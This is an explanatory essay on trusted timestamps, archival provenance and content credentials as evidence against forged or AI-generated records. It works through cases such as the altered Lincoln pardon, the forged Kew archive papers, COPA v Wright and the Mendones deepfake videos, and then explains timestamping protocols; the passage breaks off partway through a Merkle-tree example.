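# Timestamps, archives and content credentials as evidence against AI-made forgeries

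## What can a date prove about whether a record is genuine?

A digital file has no reliable record of its own age. Its owner can change the date stored with it, and a copy altered last week looks no newer than the original. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed the trusted timestamp, which is evidence that a file existed at or before a stated time and that outsiders can check. One intended use was to help inventors prove that they wrote down an idea before a rival did. Software companies now also use timestamps to show that a programmer signed a piece of code before the signing key leaked. Generative AI, software that produces pictures, speech and text on request, has given timestamps a further use.

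That use exists because people can no longer tell much by looking at a picture. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had 165 people sort real photographs from pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, 20 at a time. Their average accuracy was 54%, a little better than guessing, though Pavão had deliberately chosen hard cases. Software may do better, but *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on it alone. A capable enough generator might reproduce an authentic picture exactly, and then nothing in the picture could reveal where it came from. Wrong verdicts also make it easier to dismiss authentic footage as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

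So some archivists, journalists and engineers look for evidence outside the picture, such as a timestamp, an archive's account of who has held the record, or a Content Credential, which is a signed record of origin and edits attached to the file. Old material may need such evidence most. In *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, a *New York Times* opinion piece, Shapiro and Mattmann (2024) reasoned that once new files routinely carry marks of origin and people learn to distrust files without them, everything older becomes easier to doubt. They wanted AI companies to make time-stamped copies of the historical record so that anyone could compare a doubtful document with the stored version.

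### Hashes and signatures

Such a comparison works through a hash, a short number of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any length. Haber and Stornetta describe hashes as easy to compute, but it is computationally infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. Changing one pixel of a photograph therefore changes its hash. Nobody can rebuild the photograph from the hash, so its owner can publish the number and keep the picture private.

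Starling Lab's *Authenticated Attributes* (2024), an essay from a Stanford research group that works on verifying digital records, compares a hash to the numbered plastic seal on a lorry's doors. The shipper sends the number ahead by a separate route, and the receiver checks it against the seal on arrival. A match rules out tampering on the road but doesn't show what was loaded. Hashes have the same limit, because a forgery hashed on the day it was made will always match its hash.

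A hash is useful for dating because it cannot come before its file. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) argue that this holds because it is infeasible to make a document to fit a hash chosen in advance. If a newspaper printed the number *y* on 1 June, and someone later produces a file *x* whose hash *h*(*x*) equals *y*, then *x* must have existed by 1 June.

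A digital signature is a code that the signer makes with a secret key. It lets anyone check who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. The glossary entry *digital signature* from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the signer cannot later disown the signature. Signatures are easy to confuse with timestamps because people often sign statements about dates. *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. If Alice signs a statement that a photograph dates from 2023, a reader learns only that Alice claimed this, and the date is only as reliable as she is. A timestamp from 2023 shows that the file existed by then, whether or not Alice is honest.

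### Unaltered, authentic and true

"Genuine" covers several properties, and a date is better evidence for some than for others. *The logic of archival authenticity* (Kastenhofer, 2015) sets out how ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, separates them. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. It is authentic if it is what it purports to be and the purported person made or sent it at the purported time. It is reliable if what it states is accurate.

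Whether a record is authentic is a separate question from whether its content is accurate. Kastenhofer describes medieval English clergy whose churches had received land by word of mouth, or whose charters had burned. To protect the property under new rulers, the clerics wrote charters and gave them earlier dates. Such a charter was inauthentic because nobody had written it on its stated date, but it could still accurately record who owned the land. More commonly, a letter's named author really did write it on the stated date, but it is full of lies. The Society of American Archivists warns in its dictionary entry *authenticity* that the content of an authentic record is not necessarily reliable.

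Matching hashes establish a record's integrity, meaning that it has not changed since someone recorded the original hash. A date is evidence of one part of authenticity, when the record was made. For the rest, archivists rely largely on provenance, the documented origin and later history of a record. The George W. Bush Library, a US presidential archive, includes in provenance both the circumstances that led to an item's creation and the people and institutions that have since held it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the standard behind Content Credentials, defines provenance as the facts about a digital file's history. It acknowledges that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true.

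### The two kinds of date

A trusted timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, called the not-later-than date. A record also has a not-earlier-than date if it contains something that nobody could have known before then. According to Bayer and colleagues, a document's maker can prove that it came after some moment by reporting an event in it that nobody could have predicted. They say the maker can also prove that it came before some moment by using it to cause an event that other people can observe, such as the printing of its hash.

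Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) explains not-earlier-than dates with the familiar example of a hostage photographed holding that day's newspaper. Nobody could have known the headlines the day before, so the kidnappers must have taken the picture that day or later. The newspaper doesn't show how much later, since a kidnapper could pose someone with an old front page at any time. But the picture must have been taken before it reached the family, which leaves only a few hours between the newspaper's publication and the delivery.

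Image editing weakens this proof. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that criminals alter photographs from social media and send them to families as proof that they hold a relative. If a forger added today's front page to a photograph from last summer, the newspaper would still show that the edited file was made no earlier than today, but not when the person was photographed.

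A not-later-than date doesn't show how long a record existed before it was stamped. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that if any amount of time may pass between creation and stamping, a timestamp is only evidence that nobody has made the document appear older than it is. A letter written in 1987 and stamped in 2024 gets a 2024 date. They noted that making stamping part of the act of creation could close this gap. A telephone exchange, for instance, could require data from the previous call before it put through the next, which would set an earliest and a latest possible time for each call. *TimeMark* (2026) raises the same problem for text from a language model. If a user saves the text in a file and stamps it, the stamp certifies when the user registered the file, which may be long after the model produced the text.

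The timestamp from registering a file's hash shows only the latest date the file could have been created, so Starling Lab claims too much when it calls registration a ["birth certificate" for digital data]().

### Proof of technology

For a record that someone suspects of being AI-made, the latest possible date may be enough. Starling Lab gives the name "proof of technology" to an argument that runs as follows:

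1. This file existed by date D.
2. No tool available by D could have generated it.
3. So it was not AI-generated.

Archivists already use the date a tool was invented to identify inauthentic records. In the George W. Bush Library's example, a typed document is inauthentic if its provenance places it before the invention of the typewriter. The typing is certain, so the claimed date must be wrong. A timestamp allows the reverse inference, because the date is certain and a tool invented later can't have made the record.

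Haber and Stornetta also made an early version of Starling Lab's argument. They used the term "tamper-unpredictable" for documents that nobody had the knowledge or motive to tamper with until long after their creation. If a company timestamps all its papers every day, then by the time a lawsuit shows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to rewrite them. They thought most photographs and recordings belonged in this class, so timestamping could help to tell an original photograph from a retouched one. Starling Lab's argument relies on the absence of a tool, rather than the absence of motive or knowledge.

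A timestamp proves that a file existed by D only if the hash function is sound, the stamp is honest and the file is unchanged. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post objected that if a website recompresses an old photograph to save space, the new file has a new hash and the old stamp no longer matches it. The post's author answered that the owner can prove the date of an archived copy of the old file, then persuade people that the difference between the two files does not matter. This can work, but only if somebody kept the old copy, and people must still judge whether the difference matters, because a hash cannot settle that.

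Cryptography does not support the claim that no AI tool could have made the record by date D. A reader has to establish that from what researchers had published and companies had released by then. This evidence cannot rule out a more advanced secret program, which is a remote worry if D is many years before the first convincing generators and a real one if it is only a few months before them. Programs became able to produce convincing photographs, voices and paragraphs at different times, so "before generative AI" is a different date for each. Starling Lab's *Timestamp Verification* advises institutions to register historic records before "the generative AI inflection point", a phrase that implies a single date. The strength of the claim also depends on the particular record. A sharp photograph of a crowd would have been much harder to synthesise than a blurred thumbnail, and the claim is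 worth little for a two-line typed memo, since a forger never needed AI to write one.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is narrow. Starling Lab acknowledges this, and expects timestamps to take people back to the older argument over whether a picture looks "PhotoShopped". In 2015 the organisers of the World Press Photo contest disqualified up to 20% of the entries that reached the penultimate round because the photographers had manipulated them or processed them carelessly, TIME reported. The next year they rejected 16% of 174 finalists, seven for cloning (copying one part of a picture over another) and 22 for extreme processing, according to TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest*. All of those files could have received valid timestamps on the day the photographers submitted them.

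A date is even less able to expose a false caption or a staged scene, because the file may be exactly what the camera recorded. In 2015, World Press Photo withdrew a prize from Giovanni Troilo's series on the Belgian town of Charleroi. RTÉ's *World Press Photo award withdrawn over 'violation'* reported that Troilo had taken one of the pictures in Molenbeek, which is in Brussels. The Mail & Guardian's *'Contemporary Issue' World Press Photo award withdrawn over manipulation* (2015) reported that critics had also accused him of staging, though the organisers said they withdrew the prize because of misleading information. An accurate timestamp on the Molenbeek picture would not have shown where it was taken.

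A missing or late timestamp does not prove that AI made a file.

### One photograph, stamped in 2015 or in 2024

In an invented example, a sharp photograph shows several hundred people outside a factory, with legible banners, and its caption says they were on strike in the spring of 2014. The photographer's agency first had the file timestamped in December 2015 in one version of events, and in December 2024 in the other. The file is identical in both versions, and so is its hash.

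The 2015 stamp lets a reader compare the photograph with what image generators could do at the time. *Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (November 2015) presents alignDRAW, a system that produced pictures from written captions. Its output was "slightly blurry", so the researchers added a separate sharpening step and left generating sharp images directly to future work. One system is not a survey of the field, but its results were very far from a crowd with legible banners. The reader can conclude, with about as much confidence as this area allows, that no image generator made the photograph.

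The same stamp also rules out any claim that the picture shows something that happened after 2015. Fact-checkers routinely use this kind of evidence, and a dated publication can serve as the timestamp. In early 2022 people shared a picture of tractors blocking a Dutch road as if it were from the day before. Full Fact's *Picture of tractors in the Netherlands has nothing to do with Canada* pointed to a German newspaper article from December 2019 that included the same picture.

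The stamp also helps if a second version turns up in 2026 with different words on the banners. Starling Lab advises believing the earlier of two stamped images, because "tampered images don't go back in time". That holds when the original is one of the two. If a forger had stamped an altered copy in 2015 and the agency had never stamped the original, the forgery would have the earlier stamp.

The 2015 stamp does not rule out anything a person could have done by then with a camera, some extras and an image editor. It also does not show that the photograph was taken in the spring of 2014. The photograph could be from 1999, unless something in it, such as a car model or a name on a banner, shows that it was taken later.

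The claim about tools fails for the 2024 stamp. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura (2025) tested 50,444 people on 149 real photographs and 450 pictures from diffusion models, the type of image generator in general use in 2024. They found that such pictures can appear indistinguishable from authentic photographs, although many contain telltale errors, and that people's accuracy varied with scene complexity and viewing time. The strike photograph could therefore date from 2024 or 2014, and the stamp gives no reason to prefer either.

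A timestamp rules out every forging tool that arrived after it was made. As the Effective Altruism Forum post explains, today's detection methods then have to catch only forgeries made with tools that existed at the time of the stamp, rather than with today's tools. In 2036, an expert examining a photograph stamped in 2024 will need to rule out only generators from 2024 and before. How much this helps depends on whether detection improves, and even better detection will find nothing if a 2024 generator left no errors in the picture.

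In December 2024, the agency could also sign a statement that its photographer took the picture in 2014, and timestamp the statement together with the file. A reader would then know that the agency was making this claim by that date and that nobody invented it later to suit a dispute. For the ten years before that, the reader has only the agency's word and whatever records it kept.

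## Which forgeries have depended on a false date or false custody?

An honest institution can still hold misleading records. From 1998 until 2011 the US National Archives gave the wrong year for a pardon handwritten by Abraham Lincoln, because someone had changed a digit in the date while the document was in the archive's custody.

### One digit on a Lincoln pardon

On 14 April 1864 Lincoln pardoned Patrick Murphy, a Union soldier facing execution for desertion. When the US National Archives (1998) announced that researchers had found the pardon among hundreds of forgotten Lincoln papers, it gave the date as 14 April 1865, the day John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln. That date would have made the pardon one of the president's last official acts. The archive displayed it in Washington, and Thomas Lowry, who had found it, cited it in a book.

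The text, signature, paper and provenance of the Lincoln pardon were genuine, and only the year was false. Trevor Plante, an archivist, noticed that the "5" in 1865 looked darker than the other digits and seemed to cover another number. According to the National Archives (2011), the historian Thomas Lowry confessed in January 2011 that he had altered the year in one of its research rooms. He has since denied doing so, according to Barakat's Associated Press report, *Virginia Historian Thomas P. Lowry Denies Tampering with Abraham Lincoln Pardon*. The matter never went to court because the time limit for a prosecution had passed.

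A photograph of the pardon, timestamped before Lowry started on the files in 1997, would have exposed the change. Its hash would not have matched that of a new scan, since two scans of the same sheet give different files, but anyone could have read the "4" in the old picture. However, no researcher had gone through these files systematically before Lowry and his wife did. The Civil War produced about 80,000 Union courts martial, and nobody had much reason to photograph one deserter's papers.

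A photograph of the page timestamped in 1998 would have been worse than no photograph. It would have correctly proved that the page read 1865 by then, and a careless reader could have taken this as support for the date. The archive's press release has the same defect. It is good evidence that the false year was in circulation by 13 February 1998, but it doesn't show what the page said during the 134 years before that.

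The archive held the pardon throughout, so its chain of custody (the documented sequence of who held a record and under what controls) had no gap that would have warned anyone. A custody record usually shows who had access to a document, and Lowry's access was legitimate. To detect whether a reader altered a document, an archive also needs evidence of what the document looked like beforehand.

### Forged papers in genuine files

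A forger added whole documents to files at the UK National Archives in Kew. The historian Martin Allen cited papers from the archives' files in three books about Britain and the Nazis. According to Lewis, in *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, the books claimed that the Duke of Windsor leaked secrets to help Hitler and that British agents murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, on Churchill's orders. The accepted view is that Himmler killed himself.

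The National Archives' catalogue entry, *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*, describes the slow discovery of the forgeries. A historian of the Second World War wrote to the archive in October 2004 to question the papers, but a limited examination reached no firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton, a journalist at the Daily Telegraph, also raised doubts, and his newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five documents under the archive's supervision. All five were forgeries, and an investigation with the police brought the total to 29.

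Some of the evidence was anachronistic. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that examiners found laser-printed letterheads on letters supposedly written in 1945 by Churchill's minister of information. Laser printers date from the 1970s. The Irish Times' *Integrity of archives* also mentions forged signatures and wrong names and titles. According to Fenton's *Martin Allen*, the 29 papers lay in 12 separate files, but the forger had typed them all on four typewriters, a pattern that no single document could reveal. Once the archive knew what the forgeries had in common, it judged six more papers on their formatting, dating and style, without a laboratory test.

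No one has proved who planted the forged Himmler documents. The Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005) reports that Allen told reporters he thought he had been "set up". Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to take the case to court. Fenton describes a theory that intelligence agents discredited Allen by swapping genuine incriminating papers for forged ones.

The only evidence of the forged papers' provenance was their place in a box. Historians trust a letter in a ministry's file because they assume it arrived with the rest of the file, and here that assumption was wrong. The archive could document where each file had been, but not each sheet. A scan of every page, made and timestamped when the file arrived, would have exposed the additions. It would also have tested the theory that the forgeries had replaced genuine papers, because it would have shown any originals that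 were later removed. Without such a scan, laboratories could show that the papers were false but not what, if anything, they had replaced.

If the archive had scanned a forged letter and signed the scan with a Content Credential, the signature would have been valid, but a reader who ordered the digital copy would have learned only that the scan came from Kew. The archive has since moved the forgeries from their files to a separate series, which it classes as "non record material". Dawn reported that the archive also promised cameras in the research areas.

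### A disk image offered as a time capsule

Craig Wright, an Australian with a background in computer security, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin. Satoshi published Bitcoin's design, known as the White Paper, on 31 October 2008. To show that he had been developing the idea before then, Wright relied on backdated records, which were made to appear older than they were. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA, not to be confused with C2PA) asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not Satoshi. Mr Justice Mellor did so after a trial in early 2024, and found in *COPA v Wright* (2024) that Wright had lied "extensively and repeatedly" and had forged documents "on a grand scale".

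COPA's forensic examiner, Mr Madden, reported on 1 September 2023 that many of Wright's original documents showed signs of alteration. Wright then said he had found an old hard drive that month. It held a disk image, a single-file copy of a computer's entire drive, taken from a machine at BDO, the accountancy firm where he had worked. He said the image dated from 31 October 2007, exactly a year before the White Paper, and that he had edited nothing in it since. His side called the documents inside "at least very strong evidence" that he was Satoshi.

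Mellor set out the examiners' findings in a 150-page appendix, the High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024). Much of the disk image was authentic, copied from a computer last shut down in July 2007, but somebody had opened the copy in September 2023 and added files. Windows labels each file with the user account that created it, and over 99% of the user documents, more than 165,000, had labels that fitted the 2007 computer. Seventy-one of Wright's new documents had a different label, including every one that supported his claim to be Satoshi. Logs within the image recorded editing on 17 September 2023, and the 2007 computer's version of Windows did not keep logs of that kind. Wright's own expert, a Mr Lynch, agreed with Madden that the image was not authentic and that a user had edited it between 17 and 19 September.

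Like the files at Kew, the disk image was a large, mostly genuine collection with a few forgeries. Someone checking a random sample of 100 documents would very probably have found nothing wrong.

Whoever edited the image had set the computer's clock to 2007, so the dates visible to an ordinary user matched Wright's story. Such dates are weak evidence even when nobody has forged anything. Madden accepted in cross-examination that a file's creation date may only show when somebody copied it, and that a "last accessed" date may come from a virus scan. The examiners relied instead on contradictions, such as files that appeared to have been created after they were last modified, and on what the documents contained.

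### What the anachronisms proved

An anachronism gives a record a not-earlier-than date. The documents inserted into the image had several:

- Wright offered a handwritten note as work from before the White Paper. Its scan came from a Xerox model first produced in February 2015, the same model he used in December 2023 to scan one of his witness statements.
- Two papers came from a version of a text editor that belongs to the May 2020 update of Windows 10.
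- An early draft of one paper mentioned the Data Protection Act 2018. In the version that Wright disclosed, the phrase was "data protection law globally".
- Drafts of another paper cited articles from 2016 and 2017. In the disclosed versions, question marks had replaced the years.
- A paper by "Satoshi Nakamoto", dated 15 September 2007, had a draft section that opened with "Certainly, here's the LaTeX code for Section 7". LaTeX is a typesetting system, and Madden judged the passage to be typical of a reply from ChatGPT.

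A leftover line of chat exposed the last of these, an AI-written document presented as a historical one. The line was missing from the version that Wright disclosed. Madden found the line, as well as the mention of the Data Protection Act and the dates of the cited articles, only because he recovered earlier copies of the image that someone had deleted in September 2023. The phrase "the original Bitcoin white paper" in one draft had become "the proposed timecoin system" in the disclosed version.

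The drafts contained visible anachronisms, many of which were gone from the finished forgeries. If the deleted copies had been unrecoverable, the court would still have had the account labels and the logs, but someone reading only the text of the disclosed paper on data protection would have found no reference to a law from 2018. An anachronism can show that a document is later than its stated date, but a document without one may be either old or carefully forged.

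Forgers can also learn from what examiners find. After Madden's first report, all but one of Wright's new documents were in file formats that store little or no information about their history. His original disclosure had contained no files in such formats. COPA asked the court to infer that he had chosen formats that gave a forensic examiner less to work with. Mellor called most of the forgeries "clumsy", so the case is poor evidence of how a patient forger would fare.

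The same drive held a password-protected file that Wright dated to 2009. Madden established that it contained a copy of one of the deleted images, with an identical hash. A file from 2009 cannot contain text from ChatGPT. When asked for the password, Wright said he had lost it when hackers attacked him in 2020.

### When the date of an object is itself uncertain

Detecting an anachronism requires knowing when the item in question first existed, which can be hard to establish. Wright produced handwritten minutes of an August 2007 meeting on a printed notepad page. The manufacturer's representatives said that the first proof of the pad dated from 2009 and that the pad first shipped in 2012. On the last day of the trial, Wright's counsel handed up a printout from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, that appeared to show the pad on an Australian shop's website in July 2009. Mellor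 remarked that the printout lacked the usual footer giving the retrieval date.

Even if the printout was reliable, it dated the pad only as far back as 2009. Mellor nevertheless gave Wright the benefit of the doubt and assumed that the pad was available before Wright left BDO in December 2008. He wrote that the notepad evidence alone might have made a finding of forgery unsafe.

Mellor based that finding on different evidence. Wright's other documents on the same theme were forged or inauthentic, and the content of the minutes was too convenient. They listed a task, "Finish DOC", for October 2008, the month in which Satoshi published the White Paper. Mellor thought it most unlikely that anyone had predicted this so accurately more than a year ahead. An anachronism of knowledge like this is weaker evidence than an anachronism of technology, such as laser printing on a document dated 1945,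 because people do sometimes finish work in the month they planned.

Checking a document's date properly can take a lot of work. Wright's copy of a journal article was dated 2008, and Madden found an otherwise identical copy online dated 2015. To find out which was genuine, he went through more than 180 documents from JSTOR, the digital library that had supplied the article, and worked out which page footers it had used in which years. The footer on Wright's copy was wrong for 2008. Dr Placks, an expert instructed by Wright's side, agreed that the copy was unreliable but wanted JSTOR itself to confirm the footer's history. Madden's method requires many genuine documents with reliable dates, which an examiner of private letters will seldom have.

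### Sealed custody and open custody

Wright's account of who had held his documents changed as the evidence against them grew. In May 2023 he presented himself as the author and custodian of most of them. In October, after Madden's first report, he suggested that unnamed employees might have altered them, and said that "upwards of 70 staff members" would have had access to one of them. His counsel argued that nobody had ever called these original documents a time capsule, so signs of later editing did not prove forgery.

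This is right as a general principle. A letter written in 2007 may pick up traces of newer software when someone opens and saves it on a newer computer. But Mellor rejected the argument on the facts. One document contained a trace of the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly dated 18 August 2019, about two hours before Wright posted a copy online to support his claim to be Satoshi. Wright suggested that a shared office template was responsible, but that would have left the same trace in many documents, and Madden found many different ones.

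The argument also weakens the document as evidence, because a document that 70 people could have edited proves little about 2007 even if nobody forged it. By contrast, the disk image would have been strong evidence if it had been sealed and untouched since 2007, as claimed, but a single log entry from 2023 was enough to refute that claim.

Faced with those entries, Wright blamed a hacker, possibly a former business associate. The judgment's section *Dr Wright's various allegations that forged documents were planted* lists what this would have required. The hacker would have had to guess which 71 documents Wright would later choose as his most important. The hacker would also have had to put anachronisms into drafts, edit them out and delete the drafts, hoping that COPA's examiner would obtain the drive and recover them. Some of the documents would have had to be ready three days before the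 date Wright gave for finding the drive in a drawer. Mellor called the idea "literally incredible".

### What would have settled the Wright case sooner

If a trusted timestamping service had registered the disk image's hash in October 2007, comparing that hash with the one in 2023 would have exposed the additions and greatly shortened the argument over the image. Haber and Stornetta had published the method 16 years earlier.

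No such timestamp existed, but its absence proved nothing against Wright because hardly anyone timestamps their drafts. Timestamps would stop a forger like him only if courts came to distrust documents without them, which would also hurt honest people who never thought to timestamp anything. An honest author can avoid the whole dispute by timestamping a draft when it is written.

Mellor reasoned that the real Satoshi could have moved some of the earliest bitcoins, which requires secret keys that only their owner should hold. Wright had said publicly that a signature made with such a key shows possession of the key, not who created Bitcoin. That is a fair objection, since people can steal keys or pass them on, but such a signature would still have been better evidence than anything Wright produced.

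Records held by an outside custodian also counted heavily. In April 2019 Wright said in an interview that he would prove his claim with card statements, reasoning soundly that the bank keeps its own copies and he couldn't change them. He then sent a colleague two screenshots that appeared to show a payment in August 2008 to the company that had supplied Satoshi's email address. Madden showed that the screenshots came from 2018 or later, when the bank's online records went back no more than two years. Genuine statements for the same account did not contain the payment. Wright admitted that the records were false and said that an anonymous Reddit user had sent them to his lawyer, who had since died.

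During the trial he produced a forged email to support his account of some bookkeeping records. His former solicitors told the court when they had received access to those records, which did not match his account. For both the bank payment and the bookkeeping, the person offering the document controlled it, while someone with no interest in the outcome held an independent copy or record of the same events.

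### Deepfake witnesses in California

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the forgery was in the content of the videos. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs had no lawyer. In March 2025 they asked a California court to decide their case without a trial, and their exhibits included videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to give evidence for them. In September Judge Victoria Kolakowski ruled that two of the videos were deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of a real person, and dismissed the case for good. She declined to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution.

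Most of the evidence she relied on was visible. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes her comparison of the suspect videos with another exhibit, a video that appeared to show the real Haas. The person in the suspect videos had a different accent and different gestures, spoke in a monotone, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. A picture supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said two screenshots came from different messaging services, but the menu bars looked the same.

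The judge also made an argument from dates, which Michael Berman quotes at length on the legal-technology site EDRM. One of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, had acknowledged that AI was used in the videos and said that Haas had supplied the recording. The judge answered with the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it:

1. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's software recorded the video.
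2. Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, arrived only with version 18 and need a much newer phone.
3. So Mendones's explanation of why the person looked robotic was unbelievable.

The argument rules out Apple Intelligence on that phone as the cause of the person's robotic look, but it doesn't rule out other AI. Other companies sell programs that generate or alter video, and someone could have run one on a different machine after the recording. The inference as stated works only if Apple's features were the only AI available, which nobody suggested. An old phone doesn't date the video either, because people still use old phones. A software version gives the earliest possible date for the video, but the judge needed the latest possible date to exclude newer tools.

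She also doubted the metadata. They contained entries that cameras don't normally write, such as a copyright claim, and she suspected that somebody had added material later. She wrote that she was only "assuming the veracity of the metadata", and if they were false, the phone model proves nothing about the video.

The same facts support a better argument that doesn't depend on Apple's release dates. If the metadata were true, a phone's rear camera recorded a person sitting in front of it, and the judge had already found that the person was not Haas. So either the metadata were false or the camera had filmed someone or something else. Either way, the video was not Haas's testimony. The weak argument doesn't undermine the ruling, because the comparison with the other video supports it independently.

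Berman sees the same reasoning in *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a 2021 New York case. The plaintiff relied on a harassing text message as it had supposedly appeared on her iPhone 5, but a defence expert showed that the phone's software could not display an emoji in the message. The argument is much stronger in *Rossbach*, because the evidence was what that particular phone had displayed. Showing that the phone could not have displayed it was enough, whatever other companies' software could do. In *Mendones*, the phone's limits ruled out only one way of making the video.

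A trusted timestamp would not have stopped the *Mendones* videos, because convincing video generators were already easy to find by 2025. The court lacked custody evidence, such as an original file on the phone that recorded it, or testimony from Haas about whether she had spoken the words attributed to her. At a hearing in June, Mendones said some of the people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not reach them. A camera that signed its recordings would have given the court more to check, if the signing was sound, but an honest witness with an old phone could not have supplied a credential either.

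Kolakowski remained suspicious of four other exhibits but wrote that the court did not have the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The High Court in London had six reports from Madden, experts on both sides and about five weeks of hearings, and it needed most of these resources to establish that some files presented as being from 2007 dated from 2023. Few courts, and hardly any newsrooms or archives, can devote that much time and expertise to a doubtful record.

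| Case | What was false | How it came to light | What would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lincoln pardon (announced 2011) | The year, on a genuine document | An archivist noticed darker ink | A dated photograph from before the change; custody alone did not |
| Papers in Martin Allen's books (2005–2006) | Content, date and place in the files | Laser-printed letterheads, shared typewriters, wrong titles | A page-by-page scan made when the files arrived |
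| *COPA v Wright* (2024) | Date and custody, and much of the content | Account labels, logs, recovered drafts and anachronisms | A 2007 timestamp on the disk image, if readers had insisted on one |
| *Rossbach* (2021) | A text message | An emoji that the phone could not display | Possibly the phone company's or sender's own records |
| *Mendones* (2025) | Content, and probably metadata | Comparison with another video of the same witness | The original recording or the witness in person; a timestamp would not have helped |

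## How does a trusted timestamp work, and how long does it last?

The date stored with a file does not prove when the file was made, because it comes from a clock that the owner controls, as the 2007 dates in Craig Wright's disk image showed. Paper is harder to backdate. Haber and Stornetta describe inventors who kept laboratory notebooks with sewn-in, numbered pages, left no page blank and had a notary or manager stamp them regularly. Other people posted letters to themselves and left them sealed, relying on the postmark. These methods work because tampering with paper tends to leave marks and because somebody other than the owner handles the document. Since a digital file can be altered without leaving a mark, its timestamp has to cover the data itself, so that changing even one bit becomes apparent. Nobody should be able to get a stamp with the wrong time.

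One simple design is a "digital safety-deposit box". The user sends a copy of the file to a service, which notes the time and keeps the copy in case of a dispute. But the service then holds everyone's private documents, needs room to store them indefinitely and may lose or corrupt them. Sending only a hash of the file solves the privacy and storage problems. If the service also signs the hash together with the time and sends the result back, the user holds the evidence and the service doesn't have to keep anything.

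### A signed token from an authority

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, turned that last design into an internet standard, usually known as RFC 3161. The service is a time-stamping authority, and stamping a file takes four steps:

1. The user's program computes the file's hash and sends it to the authority, along with the name of the hash function and, ideally, a large random number.
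2. The authority checks that it recognises the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never sees the file.
3. The authority puts the hash, the current time, a serial number and the user's random number into a short record called a token. It signs the token with a secret key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The user's program checks the signature, the hash and the random number. If the random number is the one it sent, the token is a fresh reply and not a copy of an old one.

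Years later, anyone can hash the file again, compare the result with the hash in the token and check the signature. To check the signature, they need the authority's certificate, in which a certificate issuer confirms that the signing key belongs to that authority. Content Credentials use the same kind of token.

The time in a token can be very precise. If an authority gives the time as 12:00:00 with an accuracy of one second, it made the token between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, the times in two such tokens must differ by more than two seconds to establish which came first.

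A trusted timestamp depends on the authority's honesty. As Haber and Stornetta pointed out ten years before the standard, neither the hash nor the signature stops a service from signing a false time. Adams and colleagues set no general security rules for authorities. They expected each authority to publish its policies, and users to avoid authorities whose policies they found unsatisfactory. Some governments have gone further. European Union law, for example, presumes that timestamps from approved authorities are accurate.

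### Linking each stamp to its neighbours

Haber and Stornetta tried to make it impossible for a service to issue a false stamp by putting information from each stamp into the next. Suppose a client makes request number 102. Her certificate includes the hash from request 101 and a further hash that depends on all earlier requests. Once request 103 arrives, the service also tells her who made it. Anyone who doubts her stamp can ask client 103 for his certificate and check whether it contains her hash. They can then go on to client 104, or back to client 101, for as long as they like.

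To backdate a document to a moment last March, the service would have to put the document's hash into the certificates it issued just afterward, which other clients already hold. It can't postdate a document either, because the certificate would have to include requests that have not arrived yet. The only fraud left is to invent a chain of clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

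The scheme depends on clients keeping their certificates. The service can ease this burden by linking each request to several later ones, so that a challenger needs to find only one of those clients. The date is only as precise as the gap between neighbouring requests, which is a problem for a service with few customers.

Their other proposal needs no central service. A random-number program uses the document's hash to determine which members of a large group must sign it with the time. A forger can't choose these witnesses directly, but can keep making small changes to the document until the hash selects only accomplices. If half the members were corrupt and each timestamp needed 50 witnesses, this would take about 2^50 attempts on average, or roughly a thousand trillion.

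Haber and Stornetta later founded Surety to sell linked timestamps. In 1995 the company began printing a weekly hash among the small notices in *The New York Times*. Each hash covered the stamps Surety had issued since the last one. This protects against the invented chain, because a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. Bayer and colleagues had recommended newspapers for this reason in 1992, noting that libraries keep them on microfilm.

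A checker can date a document to within a week using the newspaper alone, but has to rely on Surety's clock and the order of that week's stamps for the day or hour.

### Proving one document among a million

If a service prints a hash after every million stamps, a checker may have to follow up to a million links to get from a document to a printed hash. Bayer and colleagues reduced this to 20 by using a Merkle tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had described in 1980.

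For example, to timestamp eight documents, A to H, the service first hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result to get a new hash, AB, and does the same to get CD, EF and GH. It repeats this with those four hashes to get ABCD and EFGH, and once more to get one hash for all eight documents, called the root. The service publishes only the root.

The owner of document C needs three other hashes to prove that C was in the tree, namely D, AB and EFGH. A checker proceeds as follows:

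1. Hash document C and join the result with D to get CD.
2. Join AB with CD to get ABCD.
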